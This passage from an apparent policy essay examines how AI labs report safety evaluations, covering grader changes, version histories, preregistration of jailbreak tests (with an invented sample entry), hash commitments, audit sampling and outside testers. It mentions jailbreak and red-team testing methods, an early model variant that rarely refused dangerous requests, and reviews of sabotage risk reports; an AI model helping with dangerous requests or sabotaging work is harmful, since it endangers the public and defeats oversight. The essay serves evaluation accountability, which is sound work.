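Comparing B with A₂ is fair because both faced the same prompts and grader. Comparing B with A₁ mixes the difference between the models with the changes to the prompts and grader. Comparing A₂ with A₁ doesn't isolate the effect of any one change, because the model version, prompts and grader may all have changed. OpenAI's tables often have this structure. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

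HealthBench is an exception. The scores for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models are identical in the July and September cards, so a reader can combine the two tables.

OpenAI also couldn't check one of its predictions because it had changed its method. In April, it estimated how often GPT-5.5 would break its content rules in real use. By July, it had real conversations to compare with that estimate, but its simulation method had changed so much that it called a fair comparison "infeasible". It promised to prioritize such checks in later cards. If OpenAI had also run the old method for one more release, readers could have learned how much to trust its forecasts.

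### A gain that comes from the grader

A lab may have good reasons to replace a grader. When OpenAI added results to the GPT-5.6 card in August, it reported improving the grading in one group of tests to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to trick. But a better grader can make a new model look safer than the old model when it isn't.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the old and new models each give 100 unsafe answers and 900 safe ones. The old grader catches 90 percent of the unsafe answers but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It therefore flags 135 of the old model's answers (90 unsafe and 45 safe), so the old model's published score is 86.5 percent.

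The laboratory then switches to a grader that still catches 90 percent of unsafe answers but wrongly flags only 1 percent of safe ones. The new grader flags 90 + 9 = 99 of the new model's answers, for a score of 90.1 percent. A reader comparing the two launch documents sees a gain of 3.6 points, though the new model is no safer. Running both graders on both models shows that the gain came from the change of grader.

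| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| New model | 86.5% | 90.1% |

The models score the same within each column, so the whole gain comes from the change of grader, shown across each row. Readers couldn't tell this if the laboratory published only the top left and bottom right cells.

Changing the grader could also hide a decline in safety. If the new model gave 120 unsafe answers, its score would be about 88.3 percent, which is higher than the old model's published 86.5 percent. Comparing it with the new grader's score for the old model, 90.1 percent, would show that safety had got worse.

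If only the grader has changed, a laboratory that saved the old model's answers can do this check by scoring them with the new grader, without running the model again. If the prompts have changed too, the laboratory has to run the old model in the version it originally tested. That is a reason to keep a copy of each released model even after customers have stopped using it.

A single conversion figure, such as "add 3.6 points to older scores", usually wouldn't work because a new grader or test can change some models' scores more than others'. When OpenAI updated its reviewer test, Sol's failure rate rose by 2.3 points and Astra's stayed at zero. Laboratories should therefore run the old and new versions on several models for at least one release before dropping the old one.

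### Upkeep of the pages

OpenAI promised periodic updates to its 2025 hub, but stored copies of the page conflict, so they don't show how often OpenAI updated it or whether it kept the page current. A dated log of updates on the hub would have shown both.

Anthropic dated its Model Report October 2, 2026. The first entries cover the 5.5 models and Fable 5.1, which fits that date. Anthropic released the next versions on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a reader who knows both dates will not mistake the October report for a summary of the newest models.

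A single date for the whole report is less helpful for individual entries. Anthropic gives Haiku 5.5's release date only as "October 2026". If the model came out on October 1 or 2, the report's date matches its contents. If it came out later, Anthropic added the entry without updating the report's date. Readers also can't tell when Anthropic last edited the entries for older models.

In separate entries in the report, Anthropic calls both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 "our most capable general release model to date". Both models came out in September. Each statement was presumably true when Anthropic wrote it, and keeping the older one preserves the record, but without a date on each entry, readers have to work out which came first. The Fable 5.1 entry also has a paragraph on the success rates of an earlier model, Mythos 5, in "both scenarios", but doesn't explain what the scenarios were. Anthropic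 probably copied that paragraph from an older summary.

Outsiders can keep their own record of changes. ConductAtlas logs each version of OpenAI's GPT-5 card with the time and a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. It found that OpenAI had changed links to related articles between the versions of September 2 and September 5, and it found another such change on September 7. The second change removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident. ConductAtlas judged that OpenAI was reorganizing its links and found the safety claims unchanged.

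Such a record has gaps. If OpenAI changed a score on September 3 and restored it on September 4, neither saved version would show the change. An archive that saves only text will also miss results that appear in charts, such as the one OpenAI removed from the Astra card. And an outsider has to start saving a page before it changes, so they need to know in advance that the page will matter.

### Version histories in trial registries

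Sponsors can edit their entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, but the registry itself keeps every earlier version with its date, and anyone can compare two versions side by side. Each entry also shows when the sponsor last verified the information, separately from when the entry was last updated, so readers can tell an unchanged entry that was recently checked from one that nobody has checked for years.

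Holst and colleagues (2023) used these histories on a larger scale than COMPare had, examining 1,746 trials from German university hospitals. In 23 percent of them, researchers had changed a primary outcome after the trial had started. In 8 percent the change was major, meaning that researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome.

The team also compared 292 of the trials with their published papers and found that a primary outcome had changed at some point in 161. In 41 of these, about a quarter, the change was visible only in the registry's history. Most of those 41 changes were minor, but 13 were major. Researchers disclosed a change in only two of the 161 papers.

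Researchers still changed outcomes despite the histories, and few mentioned it. But the histories preserved the evidence, so Holst and colleagues could find the changes years later without anyone's cooperation. A laboratory's change log is reliable only if the laboratory records every edit and describes it fairly. With a full version history, readers could check the log.

Laboratories could fairly object to keeping every version. An old card might contain details that help attackers, or private information published by mistake. People might also keep quoting a score after the laboratory had corrected it. The laboratory could black out sensitive passages, leaving a dated note in their place, and clearly label each old version, with a link to the current one. Software companies routinely store every version of their code, so doing the same for a few dozen web pages would take little work.

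## Registering evaluations in advance

A results page's version history starts with the first published version, so readers can't use it to find tests that the lab ran and dropped before then. A lab can cover that earlier period by preregistering its tests, which means publishing, before any results exist, a dated record of what it will measure and report. Readers can later compare that record with the results page.

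If a laboratory registered its evaluations in advance, readers would notice an omission because a registered test would have no result, and they would notice metric switching because the published metric would differ from the registered one. If the record included a reporting date, they could also see that a result was late. Because readers would know that a result should exist, a narrower range of bad scores would be worth withholding.

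Even with registration, a laboratory could choose an easy test, run it exactly as planned and publish a score of 99 percent. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* acknowledges that, for predictive models in general, registering a plan doesn't guarantee that the chosen measure captures what matters, though it may help researchers notice when they drift away from it. A laboratory could also invent a score for a registered metric, and only an audit would catch that.

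### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Each trial tested a drug or dietary supplement against heart disease in adults and cost more than $500,000 a year. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them, so unpublished trials were unlikely to distort the comparison.

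| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the later trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate. That freedom may help explain why the earlier rate was higher.

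Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60 percent before 2000 and 64 percent after), so stronger comparison treatments are an unlikely cause. Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results. Two explanations are harder to rule out: ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials.

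The trials' primary outcomes also changed, but this explains little of the decline. By a count from the study's tables, 16 of the earlier trials and four of the later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

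The main weakness is that no early trial was registered and every later one was, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Registration before publication is also a weak requirement. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so their researchers must have registered them partway through, though possibly before seeing any results. Kaplan and Irvin wrote that they could not show that registration caused the decline.

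### Registered reports in psychology

Some psychology journals offer a stricter format, the registered report. The journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 of these reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

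Researchers chose which format to use, so registered reports and ordinary papers may cover different kinds of hypotheses. Psychologists often use registered reports to repeat earlier studies, including ones they doubt. The ordinary papers came from a search for phrases like "test the hypothesis", according to *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the study. Papers with that wording may not be typical. Scheel and colleagues concluded only that less selective publication and fewer false positives were a plausible part of the explanation for the 52-point gap.

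A registered report also combines a plan with a promise to publish, and the promise may matter more. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had won a badge or prize for preregistration with similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, but they did have larger samples. The larger samples could hide some of the benefit of preregistration, since a larger study is more likely to detect a real effect, which would offset a fall in false positives.

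Similarly, in medicine, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones. One suggested reason is that companies registered the trials they expected to go well.

A laboratory should therefore promise, in the registered entry, to publish the result whatever it is, and specify how it will present it. Dechartres, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, studied 2,823 completed trials with results on the registry. For half of them, the sponsor had posted an estimate of the treatment's effect or a test of significance, and 60 percent of those results were significant. For the rest, sponsors had posted only raw results for each group. Where the researchers could calculate significance from these,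 37 percent were significant.

Sponsors may have been more likely to do a statistical analysis when the results were favorable. But the trials with statistical analyses were also larger and more often compared a drug with a placebo or no treatment, which probably explains some of the gap. An AI lab could similarly call a gain "significant" and report a decline without comment.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

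Preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a preregistered study of how the software around a model changes its measured safety. The researchers registered 29 analysis choices in advance. If each had only two reasonable options, there would be more than 500 million ways to analyze the same data. Many would give nearly the same answer, but a team that tried even a few dozen could probably find a result it liked.

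*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. Its field for linking to a preregistration was empty for every benchmark. The field was new, so some preregistrations may exist that nobody had linked. But developers also left out much simpler information. In the 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, and the developers supplied none.

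*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed standard for safety reports. It lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should state the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of questions, how the grader worked and how many times the developer ran the test. A developer could write all of this after the run. For full credit, it must also state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether it chose them before or after the run.

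One of STREAM's sample answers describes an imaginary developer that preregistered a threshold: a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work at an expert level. STREAM doesn't require preregistration. A developer can also meet the standard by disclosing that it set the threshold after running the evaluation, which at least lets readers discount it.

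*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase protocol in which evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase. By then they must have written down the purpose of the evaluation, the tests and the reasons for choosing them, what would count as success, the analysis and a timetable. Evaluators must explain every departure from the plan in the final report.

However, teams can keep the plan private and share it only with a trusted outsider or review board. That might suit a company testing a customer service bot, but it prevents readers of a safety results page from checking the page against the plan for missing tests. Carro and colleagues also designed the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory does for a frontier model.

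Other proposals are narrower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a laboratory should work out before a test what claim the result could support. For example, a test with 50 prompts can't show that a model fails less than once in a thousand tries. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that journals and conferences ask whether researchers specified the model and prompts in advance and how many configurations they tried. *Reproducibility* (2025) proposes making preregistration mandatory for AI research, but publishers and reviewers would have to agree, and they have no say over a company's website.

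Government bodies have so far offered voluntary guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026. In July, an international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). It covers automated evaluations but not tests of safeguards or red-teaming, in which people or AI models try to make a system misbehave. It therefore mostly excludes jailbreak tests, whose results are among the easiest to make look better or worse.

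### A sample entry for a jailbreak test

A registered entry for a jailbreak test could fit on one page. The laboratory, models and numbers in this one are invented.

| Field | Entry registered on March 1, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Model B, version B-1.0, the version planned for public launch. If the laboratory changes the model before launch, it will repeat the test and publish both results. |
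| Test version | Jailbreak Test 3.0, with 400 harmful requests in eight categories and automated attacker 2.1, which can send up to ten messages per attempt |
| Grader | Grader 5, an AI model, with fixed instructions. Two people will independently check 200 randomly chosen answers, and the laboratory will publish how often they disagree with the grader. |
| Number of attempts | 50 per request |
| Safeguards | Off for the primary result. A second result will have all of the product's safeguards on. |
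| Reasoning setting | The highest setting available to customers |
| Primary metric | Share of the 400 requests for which none of the 50 attempts obtains unsafe help |
| Threshold | At least 90 percent. If the model scores lower, the laboratory will report the miss in the summary at the top of the page. |
| Comparison model | Model A, in the version most customers use on March 1, tested again with the same prompts, attacker, grader and settings |
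| Presentation | Both scores with 95 percent margins of error, and a curve showing the scores after 1 to 50 attempts |
| Runs | One complete run per model. The laboratory will publish any further run and the reason for it. |
| Reporting date | The day of public launch, or June 30, 2027 if the model has not launched by then |

The laboratory could still choose a weak attacker or a generous threshold, but it would have to choose before knowing how Model B performs. The result would be due in June even if the laboratory cancelled the launch.

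When a model scores 90 percent on 400 requests, the margin of error is about 3 points in either direction. A model that scores 89 has missed a threshold of 90, though it may be no worse than one that scores 91. The laboratory can explain this and publish the margin, but it can't decide after seeing the score that the threshold was 85.

Published thresholds seem to be rare. A Singapore program for testing AI products asks participants to publish their thresholds for passing. The developer of *PRML*, a tool for fixing evaluation criteria in advance, read 29 case studies from the program. Readers could work out the rule for passing in three of them, and only one gave an explicit number. The developer has an interest in finding such gaps, but published the assessment of each document so that others can check it.

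A laboratory could also write in advance the sentence it will publish for each possible outcome. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a technical AI study, the researchers archived wording for success and failure before each experiment and ruled out lowering a threshold afterwards. All three tests in the first stage failed, and the researchers reported the failures. A safety team that had agreed on wording in advance wouldn't have to negotiate during launch week over how to describe a bad score.

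### Changing the plan when a test saturates

Because tests saturate, a plan that could never change would soon produce useless scores. An amendment lets the laboratory replace a test without being able to choose the replacement for its results. Suppose Model B scores 97.5 percent on the registered test. The laboratory could then file this:

| Field | Amendment 1, registered on June 1, 2027 |
|---|---|
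| Change | Jailbreak Test 4.0, with 400 new requests and a stronger attacker, replaces Test 3.0 as the primary test. |
| Reason | Model B scored 97.5% on Test 3.0, leaving little room to measure improvement. |
| Results already seen | Model B scored 71.0% on Test 4.0 in a pilot. |
| Results not yet seen | Any result for Model C, on either test |
| New threshold | Model C must score no more than 5 points below Model B on Test 4.0, which means at least 66.0%. |
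| Overlap | The laboratory will run and publish both tests for every model it launches before March 1, 2028. |
| After the overlap | Test 3.0 moves to an appendix. The laboratory will put a notice on the main page if a model scores below 95% on it. |
| Unchanged | Grader, attempts, safeguards, reasoning setting, metric and reporting rule |

When Model C launches in the autumn, readers get both columns:

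| | Test 3.0 | Test 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 97.5% | 71.0% |
| Model C | 98.0% | 68.5% |

Because of the overlap, readers can see that the new test is much harder and that the models are about equally safe. Model C did slightly better on one test and slightly worse on the other, and both differences could easily be chance. Without the overlap, readers would have seen only 97.5 percent for Model B and 68.5 percent for Model C, and might have concluded that safety had fallen sharply.

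The amendment is valid because the laboratory filed it before testing Model C and disclosed what it already knew. *Located but Not Releasable* also archives each amendment before any data it governs exists. If the laboratory had tested Model C first, it could still have declared the change, and COMPare would have counted the declared change as correctly reported, but readers would need to treat the new score as exploratory.

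*norregel* (2026), a recent benchmark of AI models' knowledge of Norwegian law, shows how a departure from the plan can leave doubts even when it is disclosed. The plan required the researchers to publish their list of models before any result. They saved the list on their own computer before the first run but published it only after finishing the runs and the analysis. In between, they changed two entries, one of them after discarding a run with 109 samples. Because the researchers disclosed all of this, readers know which changes to examine, though they still can't rule out that early results influenced the list.

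A registered plan can also accumulate more amendments than most readers will go through. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments to a registered audit of prediction software, and mentions those that affected its hypotheses at the relevant points in the text. A laboratory should likewise print any amendment to a primary metric, threshold or comparison model next to the score.

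An overlap period can be expensive, though. If paid experts attack the model by hand, running two tests may double the cost.

### Fixing prompts without publishing them

Publishing all 400 harmful requests would spoil the test, because developers could train models on them, deliberately or not. Some requests might also give dangerous ideas to people who want to cause harm. A laboratory can avoid both problems by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the file of requests, which keeps the contents secret but lets the laboratory prove later that the file has not changed.

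The method relies on hashes, the short codes that ConductAtlas records for each version of OpenAI's GPT-5 card. SHA-256, a common way to calculate them, produces a 64-character code. Even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code or to work out an unknown file from its code.

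For the jailbreak test, the laboratory would take these steps:

1. It puts the prompts, the attacker's instructions and the grader's instructions in one file.
2. It adds a long random string to the file and keeps the whole file secret.
3. It calculates the file's hash and puts it in the public entry, on a registry that someone else runs and dates.
4. It runs the test and publishes the scores.
5. It gives the file to an auditor, who calculates the hash again. If the two codes match, the file is the one the laboratory registered.
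6. When it retires the test, it can publish any prompts that are safe to release. To let everyone repeat the check, it has to release the complete file.

The random string stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose a laboratory sealed a file containing only a threshold, written as a whole number from 0 to 100. Anyone could calculate the hashes of all 101 possible files and see which one matched. If the file also contained a random 128-bit string, they would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ strings for each threshold.

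AI researchers already use parts of this method. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) published the hashes of five files that fixed its tests, and readers can recalculate them. The files are in a version control system, which records each change to a project, but its dates are weak evidence on their own because the owner can usually alter them. The developer of the tool *PRML* therefore has an independent service timestamp each hash. By late August 2026, the tool had no paying users, and the developer described adoption of this kind of check as close to zero.

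A hash also can't show that the laboratory used the sealed file in the test. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) dealt with this by having its software record in each run's log which version of the rules it was using. To fake the order of events, the researchers would have had to fabricate hours of model output. PRML does not yet have a standard way to link a sealed plan to a run.

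If plans are sealed, a laboratory could register 12 files, each naming a different metric, and later open only the one on which its model improved. Checking the hashes would not expose this, because every hash would be genuine. To prevent it, the registry should number all entries publicly, require a readable title and primary metric for each, and make the laboratory open every sealed file to an auditor by the reporting date. In the sample entry, only the prompts and the detailed instructions need to be secret.

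Even then, the public can't judge the quality of the hidden prompts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement about those details in the report. Readers would then trust that body instead of the laboratory, which is an improvement only if the body is competent and independent.

### Red-teaming without a script

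Skilled red-teamers follow up whatever looks promising, so nobody can list their prompts in advance. Carro and colleagues argue that preregistration allows exploration and only separates planned results from unplanned ones. But they admit their protocol is a poor fit for purely exploratory work.

A laboratory can register the conditions of expert testing in advance. For example, it could commit to giving 20 outside testers 30 hours each with a named version of the model, with safeguards on, and to reporting every successful attack above a stated level of severity. If the testers found nothing above that level in those 600 hours, readers would learn more from that result than from a statement that "experts tested the model". The laboratory could then turn any successful attacks into a fixed test and register it for the next model.

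Registering the amount of testing effort in advance doesn't control its quality, since one gifted tester may find more than ten average ones. Someone also has to rate the severity of each finding after seeing it. A laboratory could limit this discretion by publishing examples of each severity level beforehand, but new attacks won't always resemble the examples.

### Registering at the speed of launches

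OpenAI published at least one major system card a month from June to September 2026. A safety team working at that pace may see registration as another delay. *Reproducibility* cites research in which scientists said preregistration could add stress and lengthen projects, although they recommended it overall. Carro and colleagues say their protocol doesn't suit very short timelines.

Most of the work in registering an evaluation is planning the test, which a laboratory has to do anyway. Filing the plan then takes little time. In the honesty study, the researchers committed the rules for their main run and started it 18 seconds later. The norregel team published its plan on the afternoon of October 16, 2026, and had finished its runs and analysis when it published an update the next day. Both were small projects without lawyers or executives to consult, so a large company would take longer.

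A laboratory could save more time with a standing entry, registering the jailbreak test once and changing only the identifier, comparison model and dates for each new model. Carro and colleagues consider their full protocol unnecessary for routine evaluations with settled methods. A standing entry would let outsiders easily confirm that the methods were settled.

Registering evaluations in advance wouldn't help with a danger that the lab discovers three days before launch. The team should test for that danger immediately and label the result as unregistered. If half the results on a page had that label, readers would have reason to ask why.

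### Testing first and registering afterwards

A laboratory can run a test privately, see that the model does well, and then register the test as if it were new. This is the hardest objection to answer, because a laboratory tests its models long before anyone else can.

Pilots are legitimate and often necessary, so the plan should allow for them. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), a study of how to check the confidence of AI predictions, the researchers registered their plan in two parts. Before the pilot, they registered the data, the models and the rules for choosing settings. After the pilot, but before seeing any responses from the main experiment, they registered the settings those rules had selected. They kept both registrations private until they published the paper. A laboratory that registered its plans in two parts would have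 to make the registrations public earlier, or readers couldn't notice an abandoned plan.

Using new prompts for the final test stops luck in the pilot from inflating the published score, as luck does when a laboratory picks the best of several versions. But the laboratory could still use the pilot to find subjects on which Model B really is strong and register only those. Registering the same list of subjects for every model would prevent that.

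Outside researchers can solve this more neatly by registering a test for a model they can't yet use. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models from four companies, then registered a final plan on March 25, 2026, with rules for which future models would qualify. The first to qualify, Grok 4.20, became the main test, and five later models were follow-ups. The researchers could not have chosen their method to suit Grok 4.20's answers unless they had early access to it.

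A laboratory could borrow the idea by registering the tests for its next model on the day it launches the current one. It usually wouldn't have a finished version of the next model by then, but it might already have tested early versions, so the entry should list every earlier run of those tests on any version of the new model. A dishonest laboratory could leave some runs out, and an outsider would need access to its internal test records to find them.

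## Independent audit of published results

People use the word "audit" for at least three different checks on a laboratory, and a lab can pass one while failing another.

- A completeness audit checks whether the lab has reported everything it ran or promised to report.
- An accuracy audit checks whether the reported numbers are right, for instance by running a test again.
- A review of the lab's reasoning checks whether its evidence supports its conclusion, such as that a model is safe enough to release.

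Each check requires different access.

| | Run logs | Model snapshots (saved versions) | Graders | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness audit | Logs of every run, plus records of computer use | Names and dates only | Version used in each run | To ask about abandoned tests |
| Accuracy audit | Logs of the runs being checked | The exact version tested | The exact grader, its instructions and the answers it scored | To explain settings |
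| Review of reasoning | Often only summaries | Not always | Not always | To answer questions about the evidence |

The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, gives the industry's version of this list in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It describes three ways outsiders can confirm a lab's work: rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, and reviewing the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. The forum says these checks can cover "completeness", but none of them involves searching a company's records for results it left out.

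### Why rerunning tests isn't enough

Suppose a laboratory ran 12 tests and published four. An auditor who reruns those four and gets the same scores can truthfully certify every number on the page. The audit doesn't cover the other eight because the auditor took the list of tests from the page.

To find unpublished results, the auditor has to go through the lab's log of runs and check whether the lab published each result and, if not, why. Many omissions will have an innocent explanation, such as a broken script or a trial of a half-built test. The lab and the auditor therefore need to agree beforehand on a rule for which runs count. The auditor also has to check that the log is complete, for example by comparing it with the lab's records of computer use.

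Registration makes part of the audit easy, as it does for the public tracker of trial reporting, but auditors can find unregistered tests only in the lab's own records.

Rerunning tests can expose a narrower kind of selection, in which a lab runs the same test several times and publishes only the best score. If chance typically moves a score by 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A single rerun can't show this because a gap that size could be luck. But if an auditor reruns 22 such tests, the published scores will exceed the new ones by an average of about 2.3 points, give or take 1, which is hard to explain by luck.

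### Checking a sample

An auditor doesn't have to check everything. If a share q of a lab's registered results is misreported and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one misreported result is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the published results are misreported (q = 0.1) and the auditor checks 22 of them (n = 22), the chance that all 22 are correct is 0.9²², or about 0.098. The auditor therefore has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one misreported result. If errors are rarer, the auditor needs a much larger sample to have the same chance of finding one.

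| Share of results misreported | Sample needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The formula treats each draw as independent, which is nearly true when the list is long. If the list has only 100 results and 10 of them are wrong, the chance rises to 93 percent.

The other assumptions matter more. The auditor must draw at random from a complete list, and the lab must not be able to change its results once it knows which ones the auditor has drawn. The auditor also has to recognize every error. If the check catches only 70 percent of misreported results, the chance of finding one in a sample of 22 falls to 80 percent. Small exaggerations are easy to miss because a model's answers, and therefore its scores, can vary between honest runs. An auditor can avoid that problem by rescoring the answers the lab saved from its original run.

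Finding no errors in a small sample also doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. If 12.7 percent of the results were wrong, an auditor who checked 22 of them would still find no errors about one time in 20.

If the lab picks the 22 results itself, it can pick 22 correct ones, leaving the auditor no chance of finding an error. Removing only a few results from the list also weakens the check. Suppose 10 of 100 results are wrong and the lab withholds eight of those as too sensitive to share. The auditor then draws 22 at random from the remaining 92, only two of which are wrong, and has a 42 percent chance of finding an error. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the public registry and count any result the lab won't open as a failure until someone independent has looked at it.

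According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside testers usually rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to find important errors, but it doesn't support an estimate of how common errors are on the rest of the page. An auditor could check 22 results chosen at random and also check the worrying ones.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor with full access still may not report what the records show if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this, from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

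Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the licenses of dishonest auditors. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, much less than it cost to take and analyze the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

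The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
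4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust. Back-checks at the same plants found that 59 percent did. For 73 percent of plants, auditors had reported readings just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

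The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change in incentives probably mattered more than which firms took part.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to clean up.

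Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers note that auditors and back-checkers might have started colluding later.

### From factories to AI labs

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI lab picks its testers, pays them and decides whether to invite them back, because they then have a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be. The same remedies could also apply. Labs could pay into a common fund, someone else could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat part of the auditors' work. These back-checks would in one respect work better for AI, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day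 to day, so the second team can test exactly what the first team tested.

Random assignment of auditors would be harder for AI labs than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. Very few organizations can test a leading AI model for, say, its ability to help make biological weapons, and they need time to learn a lab's systems. For similar cases, such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

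Gujarat's auditors also measured standard pollutants against fixed legal limits. An AI safety score depends on the prompts, the grader and the settings, so two honest auditors could disagree. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that didn't submit an audit, but under a voluntary system an AI lab that dislikes its auditor can stop taking part.

The new system also did not lead more plants to submit audits, though it made auditors more honest and improved the reports that were submitted. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of the plants under it submitted no audit, about the same as in the year before the experiment. Among plants under the old system, the most polluting may have been the most likely not to submit one.

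### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outsiders before a launch. Some organizations run their own tests on early versions of a model. Others review OpenAI's methods, and individual experts try the model on tasks from their field and rate how much it helps. OpenAI has given some testers versions with fewer safeguards and has let several read the model's written reasoning.

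Testing with new methods can reveal a risk that OpenAI's own tests missed, but it isn't strictly an accuracy audit, because nobody reruns those tests. In reviews of methods, outsiders assess OpenAI's reasoning. In one, they spent several weeks examining how OpenAI had estimated the worst that criminals could do with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify. OpenAI changed its method in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the advice.

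OpenAI decides which risks need outside testing, and the testers choose their own methods. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, though some decline payment, and says payment never depends on the results. But its sample contract requires testers to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

Under the contract, anything a tester learns from a version of a model that the public can't use is also confidential. If the same terms still applied in 2026, SecureBio would have needed OpenAI's permission to describe the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused dangerous requests. SecureBio did publish that finding, so OpenAI doesn't seem to block every unfavorable result, but readers can't know whether it has blocked others.

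### Labs testing each other

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Each company ran its own tests rather than auditing results the other had published. It is unclear whether either could have stopped the other from publishing, or how they divided the costs.

A competitor has the skills to do this work and a motive to look for faults. But the two companies knew they were about to publish results on each other's models, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

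### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of these reviews. For that review and for *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let METR read the text it had removed from the public versions of its reports.

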